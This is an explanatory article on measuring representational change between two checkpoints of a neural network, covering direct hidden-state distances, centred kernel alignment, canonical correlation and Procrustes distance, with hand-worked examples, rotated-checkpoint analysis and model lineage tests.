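# Comparing two checkpoints of one model: centred kernel alignment and direct hidden-state distance

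## What is compared, and the two kinds of measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using a table of weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The list a given layer produces for one input is that input's hidden state at that layer, a vector with d coordinates. The width d ranges from a few dozen in small image networks to several thousand in large language models. Training changes the weights, and a checkpoint is a set of weights saved at one point in training. The term also covers a model before and after further training, such as a general language model and a version fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, narrower dataset) to translate or to classify reviews.

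Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same architecture, so every layer of the first has a counterpart of the same width in the second. To compare them, an experimenter runs both checkpoints on a fixed list of n inputs, called the probe set, and records the hidden states at some layer. This gives two state matrices, X for the first checkpoint and Y for the second. Each has n rows, one per input in the same order, and d columns, where d is the width of the layer.

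A direct distance compares row i of X with row i of Y, coordinate by coordinate, to measure how far each hidden state has moved. A relational measure compares the inputs with one another within X and within Y, then compares the two resulting patterns. A direct distance is like checking whether each town on a map has kept its grid reference, while a relational measure is like checking whether the towns have kept their distances from each other. Rotating the map on the table changes the grid references but not the distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used relational measure.

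In a language model every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden state, so the experimenter must also choose which token supplies the row. Any figure for how much a model changed depends on that choice, and on the layer and the probe set. *Delta Activations* (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. The researchers fine-tuned three base models fifteen times each, on five subject areas, and represented each fine-tuned model by one vector: its hidden state minus the base model's, averaged over five generic instruction prompts. They scored how well these vectors grouped the models by subject, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hidden states from the last token of the prompt scored 0.61, and those from the first token scored 0.22. Replacing the generic instructions with Wikipedia text gave 0.44, and replacing them with prompts about particular subjects gave 0.42. A layer two thirds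 of the way up scored slightly higher (0.64) than the final layer.

Researchers usually compare checkpoints to see what fine-tuning changed inside the model, and in which layers. Task scores cannot settle this because, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out, two models may perform alike whether training kept the original encoding or built another that works equally well. Layer-by-layer comparisons tend to find the change late in the network. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) reports a cosine similarity near 1.0 between the first layers of the language model BERT before and after fine-tuning, and a marked drop beyond layer 10. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) fed identical images to two versions of a robot-control model, one with discrete and one with continuous action outputs, and found the difference in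 the final third of the network. Other studies track the change over time. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), for example, computes CKA between the pre-trained model and a checkpoint from every epoch of fine-tuning, and treats a falling value as drift.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran the comparison with CKA on four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The largest change was in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They also used gradients to estimate how much the task score depended on each internal connection, and checked the ranking by giving connections the signal from a corrupted input. Corrupting the 400 top-ranked connections cut performance by 79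 to 86 per cent, against 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random ones. The top-ranked connections clustered in a few layers, often not the layers that had changed most. A measure of change therefore shows where training moved the hidden states, but finding out which layers the task depends on requires an intervention.

### The direct distances

Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the hidden states of input i in the two checkpoints, and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. The plainest measure is the mean Euclidean distance:

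mean distance = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖

Its drawback is that hidden states differ in length from layer to layer, often by a large factor, so that a distance of 5 may be enormous in an early layer and trivial in a late one. Dividing by the length of the original state gives the relative distance:

relative distance = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

Cosine similarity leaves length out altogether. For one input it is the dot product of the two states divided by the product of their lengths, and the usual summary is the average over the probe set:

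mean cosine = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

A value of 1 means that every state kept its direction, and the value is 0 if every state turned through a right angle. Cosine does not depend on length, so some experimenters report length separately. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, pair one minus the cosine with the relative change in length, |‖yᵢ‖ − ‖xᵢ‖| / ‖xᵢ‖.

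Averaging the hidden states before taking the cosine gives a different quantity from the mean cosine. For its robot-model comparison, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* averaged the hidden states over 50 images and then took one cosine between the two averages. If half the states move one way and half the other, the average can stay the same even though every state has moved.

A related difficulty motivates the last of the direct distances. The average hidden state over a probe set can be long compared with the differences between inputs, and the plain cosine then mostly compares one average with the other. Centring removes the average. With x̄ and ȳ for the average states of the two checkpoints, the cosine after centring is

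centred cosine = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(xᵢ − x̄, yᵢ − ȳ)

Centring removes the mean shift ȳ − x̄, the part of the change that is the same vector for every input. Xu and colleagues used this vector to sort their fine-tuned models by subject, so it can carry information about the training.

### Linear CKA, step by step

CKA starts with the same subtraction. Centre both state matrices, so that every column sums to zero, and keep the names X and Y for the centred tables. Next form the two Gram matrices,

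K = XX' and L = YY'

where X' is the transpose of X. Each is an n by n table, and the entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ: large and positive when the first checkpoint places inputs i and j on the same side of the average, negative when it places them on opposite sides. The d coordinates have disappeared. K holds only relations between inputs.

The last step treats each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

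CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A short calculation gives a second form, which many papers print as the definition. Because L is symmetric, the numerator is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product KL, and factors inside a trace may move from the front to the back:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XX'YY') = tr(Y'XX'Y) = tr((X'Y)'(X'Y)) = ‖X'Y‖²

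Putting X in place of Y gives ‖K‖² = ‖X'X‖², and likewise for L. Therefore

CKA = ‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖)

The value lies between 0 and 1, because the numerator is a sum of squares and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Verma's *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail* gives the same derivation and spells out every matrix identity. The choice between the two forms depends on which takes less computation. For 10,000 inputs and a width of 1,000, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while X'Y has one million.

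The matrix X'Y also makes plain how the two kinds of measure are related. Its entry in row j and column k is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between coordinate j of the first checkpoint and coordinate k of the second. Expanding the squared distances between centred states gives

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(X'Y)

so the direct distance depends only on the diagonal of X'Y, where coordinate 1 meets coordinate 1 and coordinate 2 meets coordinate 2. CKA adds up the squares of all the entries, and a covariance off the diagonal counts for as much as one on it. (Procrustes distance, the direct distance left over after the best-fitting rotation, uses the same matrix too, through the sum of its singular values.)

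### Three inputs worked by hand

Take a layer of width 2 and a probe set of three inputs, with hidden states (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first checkpoint. Both columns already sum to zero, so centring changes nothing. The Gram matrix K has the rows

(4, −2, −2)
(−2, 2, 0)
(−2, 0, 2)

and the sum of its squared entries is 40.

Now suppose that further training rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees. The new states are (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The first has moved by √8 = 2.83 and the other two by 2 each, a mean distance of 2.28. The cosine between each old state and its new state is 0. But the dot products between inputs are unchanged, so L equals K and CKA is 40/40 = 1.

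Suppose instead that training triples the second coordinate and leaves the first alone. The states become (2, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first has not moved, the other two have moved by 2, and the mean distance is only 1.33. The Gram matrix L is now

(4, −2, −2)
(−2, 10, −8)
(−2, −8, 10)

with squared entries summing to 360. Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding up gives 72, so CKA = 72 / √(40 × 360) = 72/120 = 0.60. The second form gives the same answer more quickly: X'Y has 6 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 36 + 36 = 72. In the first checkpoint, inputs 2 and 3 had a dot product of 0. After the stretch it is −8, and the opposition between those two inputs has become the main feature of the layer.

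| Change to the three states | Mean distance | Relative distance | Mean cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 90 degrees | 2.28 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Second coordinate tripled | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both coordinates doubled | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The quarter-turn is the largest of these changes on all three direct distances in the table, but it has no effect on CKA, which only the stretch changes. The two kinds of measure therefore rank the turn and the stretch in opposite order, and both rankings are correct.

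The example also shows where two readings in recent papers go wrong. A layer that has turned by 90 degrees or doubled in size still has a CKA of 1, so a CKA of 1 does not mean that fine-tuning has left the layer's representation unchanged, as Li and colleagues take it to mean. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* correctly notes that a pure rotation leaves CKA at 1 however low the cosine drops, but it goes too far in saying that cosine alone cannot detect a change in the relations between inputs. The cosine falls to 0.93 under the stretch, although it cannot distinguish a stretch from a slight rotation. It misses a relational change completely only when each state keeps its direction and the lengths change unevenly. For example, doubling only the first input's state leaves all three cosines at 1, while CKA falls to 0.98.

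### Invariances

An invariance of a measure is a change to the hidden states that leaves the measure's value unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses invariances as the basis for choosing among measures. A measure cannot distinguish two state matrices that differ only by an invariance, so its invariances should be differences the experimenter is willing to ignore. The table lists four changes to the hidden states, each applied to only one checkpoint. The entries for the direct distances follow from the formulas above. The other entries agree with the tables in Klabunde and colleagues and in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA to the study of neural networks.

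| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Constant shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Euclidean distance | no | no | no | no |
| Relative distance | no | no | no | no |
| Mean cosine | no | yes | no | no |
| Cosine after centring | no | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | only if centred first | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA with RBF kernel | yes | if the bandwidth scales too | yes | no |
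| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | no | yes | yes | no |

For linear CKA, each "yes" has a one-line proof. Rotating the states replaces Y by YQ, where QQ' is the identity matrix, so (YQ)(YQ)' = YQQ'Y' = YY'. Scaling by a factor a multiplies L by a², which cancels between numerator and denominator. Centring removes a constant shift. A general linear map A, such as the earlier tripling of one coordinate, gives YAA'Y', and nothing cancels the AA'.

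The RBF row refers to a variant of CKA that replaces the dot product in the Gram matrix with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This kernel is the most common alternative to the dot product and gives near neighbours most of the weight. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ in proportion to the median distance between inputs, which preserves the invariance to scaling, and found results similar to linear CKA in most of their experiments. CKNNA, another relative of CKA, counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both checkpoints. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, also builds one table of similarities per system, but compares the two tables by correlating their entries, often by rank. Its invariances depend on the similarity measure used.

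The name "CKA" therefore doesn't specify a single calculation. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined code from five research groups and needed twelve names to distinguish the versions. The versions differ in the kernel, in the statistical estimator (some correct a bias that small probe sets cause) and in whether they output the cosine or the corresponding angle. Scores on identical data varied widely, with no simple conversion between them, so a CKA of 0.60 in one paper and 0.75 in another may describe the same amount of change.

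### The case against canonical correlation

CKA was a replacement for canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores more kinds of change. CCA finds a weighted sum of the coordinates in X and a weighted sum of the coordinates in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then finds a second pair in the same way, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, applying an invertible linear map to the hidden states doesn't change the score. Raghu and colleagues, who used CCA on neural networks in 2017, counted this as a merit because if a layer's states undergo an invertible map A, the next layer can multiply its weights by the inverse of A and the network computes the same function.

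Kornblith and colleagues proved the following theorem. Let s be any measure whose value stays the same when an invertible linear map acts on its first argument, and let X and Y be two state matrices of rank n, which requires a width d of at least n. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. To see why, note that X has n independent rows of length d, so it can be extended with d − n suitable rows to form a square, invertible matrix S. Y can be extended to an invertible matrix T in the same way. The matrix A = S⁻¹T is then invertible, and SA = T. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

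Once the width reaches the number of inputs, such a measure gives the same score to any two checkpoints whose states are linearly independent. A language model of width 4,096 with a probe set of 1,000 prompts is well within this range. Centring removes one dimension, so for centred states the problem starts at d = n − 1, which includes the three-input example with its width of 2. In that example, CCA gives a score of 1 to both the quarter-turn and the tripled coordinate. It also gives 1 if the second checkpoint swaps the hidden states of inputs 1 and 2, while CKA gives 0.70 for that swap.

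Their other objection holds at any number of inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not treat all directions in the hidden space alike: in the linear case it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to agree on the directions of largest variance. A measure invariant to every linear map discards this, because stretching a faint direction until it dominates is an invertible linear map. The contrast shows in the formulas. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of K with eigenvalues λᵢ, which are proportional to the variance along each direction, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for L. Then

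mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / d

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA is CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance it carries. In the stretched example, the two checkpoints have the same eigenvectors, so CCA gives a perfect score. The eigenvalues are 6 and 2 before the stretch and 6 and 18 after it, so the direction that carried a quarter of the variance now carries three quarters. Weighting by these eigenvalues gives a CKA of (6 × 6 + 2 × 18)/120, which is again 0.60. The drawback of the weighting is that a direction with little variance barely affects CKA, no matter what the network uses it for.

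Two earlier variants of CCA give less weight to low-variance directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each state matrix to the principal components that explain, for example, 99 per cent of its variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions and weights each correlation by how much of X it accounts for. To test these measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of ten layers each from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for the versions of CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA.

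That result established CKA's reputation, but the same paper's appendix reports a much weaker one for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The group repeated the test with ten translation encoders and 75,804 tokens, and every measure did reasonably well. They read the states at four points inside each sublayer. Linear CKA beat mean squared CCA at only one of these points (95.6 against 87.8 per cent), and at the last it scored 73.6 per cent against CCA's 95.2. For language models, the argument against CCA rests mainly on the theorem and on the fact that probe sets are seldom much larger than the width.

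### Whether the two checkpoints share coordinates

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained separately, whether from different random starting weights, with different architectures, or on different datasets. Such networks have no common coordinates. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the function the network computes unchanged, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of one network to correspond to coordinate 17 of another. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) traces this observation to a 2016 study, which found that separately trained image networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the basis vectors within them. A direct distance between two such networks is therefore close to meaningless, and a measure for comparing them must be invariant to rotation.

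Kornblith and colleagues defend invariance to rotation by noting that random starting weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction, so training is equally likely to produce a network or its rotated copy. This argument does not extend to two checkpoints of one model, because they share the same random starting weights, and fine-tuning begins in the coordinates that pre-training produced.

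Son and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same design and width that had been pre-trained on different datasets. CKA between corresponding layers was high, but the raw cosine was extremely low. Fitting one rotation per layer on 100 images raised the cosine substantially, and CKA stayed high. They then fine-tuned a single model on eight image tasks, comparing its states with the original ones every 100 steps. In most layers the cosine stayed above 0.6 without a fitted rotation. They take this to mean that fine-tuning largely preserves the coordinates, which is fair in contrast with the first pair, though a cosine of 0.6 is still an angle of 53 degrees. In language models the states can stay much closer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosines above 0.960 to the pre-trained model throughout training.

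A high cosine between hidden states does not guarantee that little has changed. In the same work, the cosine between the two checkpoints fell as low as 0.557 after the hidden states were passed through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features from a long list. A high cosine does establish that each coordinate still means roughly what it meant before, so direct distance is a legitimate measurement. CKA's invariance to rotation then becomes a drawback, because a quarter-turn of the hidden space would leave CKA at 1 but ruin the model's output unless the layers above had changed to match.

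## A checkpoint whose hidden space has been rotated

An engineer can rotate a transformer's hidden space by multiplying some weight matrices by a rotation and others by its inverse. The resulting checkpoint has different weights and hidden states but gives the same output as the original for every input. Engineers routinely do this before compressing a language model. The two checkpoints are a useful test for centred kernel alignment and direct hidden-state distance because we know in advance that they behave identically.

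### Why the outputs survive

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, W_embd. The vector is the token's first hidden state h, written here as a row of d numbers. The state then passes through a series of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Every block multiplies a normalised copy of the state by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_out and adds the product to the state. After the last block, a matrix W_head turns the normalised state into a score for each possible next token.

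Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating all the states leaves the scores unchanged. Take first the simplest normalisation, RMSNorm without learned parameters, which divides a state by its length (up to a constant factor). Choose any d by d matrix Q with QQ' = I. Such matrices include reflections and reorderings of the coordinates, and "rotation" covers them all here. Then make four replacements:

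W_embd → W_embd Q
W_in → Q'W_in
W_out → W_out Q
W_head → Q'W_head

One token's path through the altered network runs as follows.

1. The embedding lookup gives hQ where it used to give h.
2. A rotation does not change length, so RMSNorm(hQ) = hQ/‖h‖ = RMSNorm(h)Q.
3. The block's first multiplication gives RMSNorm(h)QQ'W_in = RMSNorm(h)W_in. From here until W_out, the block computes exactly the numbers it computed before.
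4. If the block used to add z to the state, it now adds zQ, and the new state is hQ + zQ = (h + z)Q.
5. Later blocks repeat steps 2 to 4, and at the end RMSNorm(h)QQ'W_head gives the original scores.

Step 4 requires every block to use the same Q, since otherwise the addition would mix two coordinate systems. SliceGPT gives each block its own rotation because it aligns each block's states with their principal components and then deletes the directions of least variance. It therefore needs an extra matrix on the residual connection around each block.

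Real normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, αⱼ. Stretching the space along the original axes is different from stretching it along the rotated ones, so step 2 would fail. Absorbing the scale into the matrix that follows fixes this. In *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), for example, the matrix W_k that computes an attention block's keys becomes Q' diag(α) W_k, and the normalisation layer keeps only the division by length. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the state's d coordinates and adds a learned offset. Multiplying the offset by W_in gives a constant that can be added to the block's input bias. The subtraction is a linear map M, which is absorbed into the matrices that write to the state, W_embd and W_out.

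Absorbing M deletes one direction of the hidden space, so it is not a rotation. If the inputs differ along that direction, CKA between the original LayerNorm model and its rotated version is below 1, even though the outputs agree. CKA is then exactly 1 only between the rotated model and the converted but unrotated one. RMSNorm models such as Llama avoid this problem if the experimenter reads the states between blocks and not after the learned scale.

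Raghu and colleagues defended CCA, as described in the previous section, by arguing that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this would hold for a transformer without normalisation, whose states could take any basis. It fails with normalisation, which divides each state by its length, because a general linear map changes the lengths of different states by different factors. Rotations and uniform scalings avoid this problem because they change every length by the same factor, and CKA ignores both.

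People rotate a language model's hidden states in practice because a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest. Quantisation, which stores numbers in very few bits, must stretch its range to fit these outliers and then rounds everything else coarsely. A rotation spreads the outliers over all the coordinates. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a normal distribution and rises with outliers. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was about 3 in all of them afterwards. The paper also applied 100 random rotations to Llama-2 7B and quantised each version to 4 bits. The best version beat the worst by 13 points of accuracy on reasoning tasks. Before rounding, all 100 compute the same function and have a CKA of 1 with the original, so CKA cannot identify the version that rounds well.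 Later methods search for a good rotation, and *ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) does so with the same matrix calculation that defines Procrustes distance.

### What the measures register

A random rotation sends any given state to a random direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a width of 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. Because the rotated state has the same length, the relative distance follows from the cosine:

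‖hQ − h‖ / ‖h‖ = √(2 − 2 cos)

At a cosine of 0, the direct distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, and about 95 per cent of states have a distance between 1.39 and 1.44. Replacing every state with an unrelated vector of the same length would give the same values. CKA is exactly 1 because the rotation doesn't change the Gram matrix.

Step 3 above offers a way to catch such a rotation with direct distances alone. Between blocks the cosine is near 0, but inside a block, after W_in, the two checkpoints hold identical numbers and the cosine is 1. No ordinary retraining would produce that pattern. (QuaRot hides it in part by adding further rotations inside the blocks.)

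### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance asks how much of the direct distance a rotation can remove. It rotates the first set of states to fit the second as closely as possible and measures what is left. For centred state matrices X and Y:

Procrustes² = min over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖²

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(Q'X'Y), so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest. Write the singular value decomposition of X'Y as UΣV', where U and V are rotations and Σ has the singular values σᵢ on its diagonal. Then

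tr(Q'X'Y) = tr(Q'UΣV') = tr(ΣV'Q'U) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ

where Z = V'Q'U is itself a rotation. No entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity, which happens at Q = UV'. The maximum is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm and written nuc(X'Y) here. Beside the two formulas from the previous section, this gives:

direct² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(X'Y)
Procrustes² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(X'Y)
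CKA = ‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖)

The direct distance uses the trace of X'Y, Procrustes distance its nuclear norm, and CKA its squared Frobenius norm, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the part of the squared distance that a rotation explains:

direct² − Procrustes² = 2 (nuc(X'Y) − tr(X'Y))

This is never negative. If the states have not been centred, the mean shift adds n‖ȳ − x̄‖² to the total squared distance.

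The three-input example from the previous section, with states (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), shows the split. The table adds a case in which training triples the second coordinate and then rotates the states by 90 degrees.

| Change | Trace of X'Y | Nuclear norm of X'Y | Direct² | Procrustes² | Explained by a rotation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1.00 |
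| Second coordinate tripled | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Tripled, then turned | 0 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Both coordinates doubled | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

The squared direct distance in the third row is four times that in the second, but Procrustes distance shows that the two checkpoints' hidden states differ only by a rotation. The last row shows that Procrustes distance, unlike CKA, is affected by a change of scale. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removes this difference by first dividing each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, which also keeps the squared Procrustes distance between 0 and 2.

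Procrustes distance is less foreign to the relational measures than its definition suggests. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that it equals the Bures distance, a measure from quantum information theory, between the two centred Gram matrices. An experimenter could therefore compute it from K and L without ever fitting a rotation. Its scale-free version is a similarity between 0 and 1:

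nuc(X'Y) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

They found only a loose relation between this number and CKA, and advise against treating the two as interchangeable.

CKA squares the singular values, so it gives high-variance directions more weight than Procrustes similarity does. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1. Further training keeps the large direction and replaces the other 99 with unrelated ones of the same variance. CKA is then 10,000/10,099 ≈ 0.99, while Procrustes similarity is 100/199 ≈ 0.50, because the 99 small directions held about half the total variance. Procrustes distance is therefore better for detecting changes spread over many weak directions.

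At a width of 4,096, the fitted rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, enough to align the two checkpoints' hidden states on a small probe set by chance. The remaining distance should therefore be measured on inputs not used to fit the rotation.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning rotates the space

Training does not necessarily rotate a model's hidden space. The loss is the same for every rotated copy of the weights, so its gradient has no component in the direction of a pure rotation, and plain gradient descent does not push the weights that way. This argument is only approximate for Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

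*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning rotates the singular vectors of two consecutive weight matrices inside one block by large angles, and that these rotations nearly cancel in the matrices' product. This is narrower than a rotation of the hidden space, because it would change the values inside the block but not the states between blocks. The derivation also treats the two matrices as a linear chain, whereas a feed-forward block has a nonlinear step between them that does not commute with a general rotation.

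*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned four copies of the language model Gemma 3 1B on one task each and found high cosines, which are direct evidence against a wholesale rotation. A random rotation would have brought the cosines near 0. But they were computed without centring, so they don't rule out a rotation among the directions in which inputs differ.

Applying tools built on one checkpoint to another also tests those directions. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the input from the hidden state, and a steering vector is a direction added to the state to change the model's behaviour. Like sparse autoencoders, both depend on the coordinates of the checkpoint they were built on, so a random rotation of the hidden space would make them useless.

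Direct comparison of hidden states can fail badly between separately trained networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fed the states of one image network into the upper layers of another that differed only in its random starting weights. Without any conversion, the cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) averaged 6.99 for a small ten-class network, far worse than the 2.30 that uniform guessing gives. A fitted linear map brought many of the combined networks close to the original accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models each trained on a single language. A search for the matching state in another model succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with raw coordinates and 88.7 per cent after one fitted rotation.

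Unlike a rotated checkpoint, a fine-tuned model can often be analysed with tools trained on the original model's hidden states. In *REEF* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the states of Llama-2-7b to separate true from false answers. It was about 80 per cent accurate on that model's fine-tuned descendants and about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, on unrelated models. Sparse autoencoders also transfer well. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, replacing the model's states with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested the 9-billion-parameter version on the chat model's own responses and found autoencoders trained on the base model almost as good as ones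 trained on the chat model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI relied on the same transfer to analyse post-trained versions of GPT-4o with an autoencoder trained on the base model.

How well a probe transfers can depend on the token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base and post-trained models. On the text's own tokens, the probes lost at most 0.15 d' on average at any depth, where d' is the gap between two classes in units of their spread. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and in one model hardly at all. Many experimenters take the last token as the row of the state matrix, so they are measuring where the coordinates are least stable.

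The coordinates are less stable under longer training and reinforcement learning. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on the checkpoint at step 200,000 of pre-training to predict benchmark performance. The better type still scored about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance, but another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks cut the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint also fell, to 0.792. About half the loss remained after refitting, so moved coordinates can account for only the other half.

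*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the sharpest failure, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A fitted rotation accounted for about half the drift. The rest required a non-rotational change in only about 16 to 64 directions. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts kept working in models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, even though the representation had rotated. The two results are compatible because a linear probe uses a single direction, which a partial rotation may leave nearly unchanged.

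Steering vectors provide a different kind of evidence against a rotation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computed the direction associated with refusing a request in base and post-trained models. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the post-trained models' directions and generally failed to steer those models. The likelier explanation is that the base model has not yet formed a clear refusal direction. A rotation would also break transfer from the instruction-tuned model to the base model, but earlier work that the paper cites successfully steered the base model with the instruction-tuned model's direction.

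Overall, the evidence indicates that ordinary fine-tuning keeps most of the coordinates and rotates some directions. The rotation is greater late in the sequence and when training is long or uses reinforcement learning. The Procrustes split measures how much of the direct distance between two such checkpoints comes from rotation.

### Lineage tests

A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another, for example when a company suspects that a competitor has fine-tuned its model and presented it as new. The competitor may have rotated or reordered the coordinates to hide the model's origin without reducing its performance. Direct distance and the cosine between the two sets of weights can't reveal the lineage after such a change, so a relational measure is the natural choice.

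Zhang and colleagues built REEF for this purpose. It runs both models on 200 question-and-answer texts and computes linear CKA between their states, usually at layer 18. Averaged over all pairs of layers, CKA with Llama-2-7b was 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma-7b, which had been trained on a further 700 billion tokens, still scored 0.996 at layer 18, although the cosine between its weights and the original's was 0.01. CKA also works on pruned models, whose layers are narrower than the original's, so a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison is undefined. A version cut to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.94 before any retraining.

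REEF also scored 1.0 on models with reordered coordinates, but this follows from the algebra, so it isn't independent evidence. In the same test, a rival method based on output scores fell to 0. A reordering that preserved the outputs could not have caused this, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have scrambled the outputs as well. They also report that fine-tuning with a loss designed to lower CKA wrecked the model, but this is evidence only about the loss they tried.

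*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-tested REEF on 34 models and found it less decisive. REEF ranked the true source first for 15 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.816 against its instruction-tuned version, well below the values Zhang and colleagues had reported for descendants of Llama. In the original experiments, the gap between related and unrelated models also varied with the probe set. It was about 0.8 on questions about common misconceptions and about 0.5 on toxic statements. A threshold set on one model family and probe set may therefore give wrong results on another.

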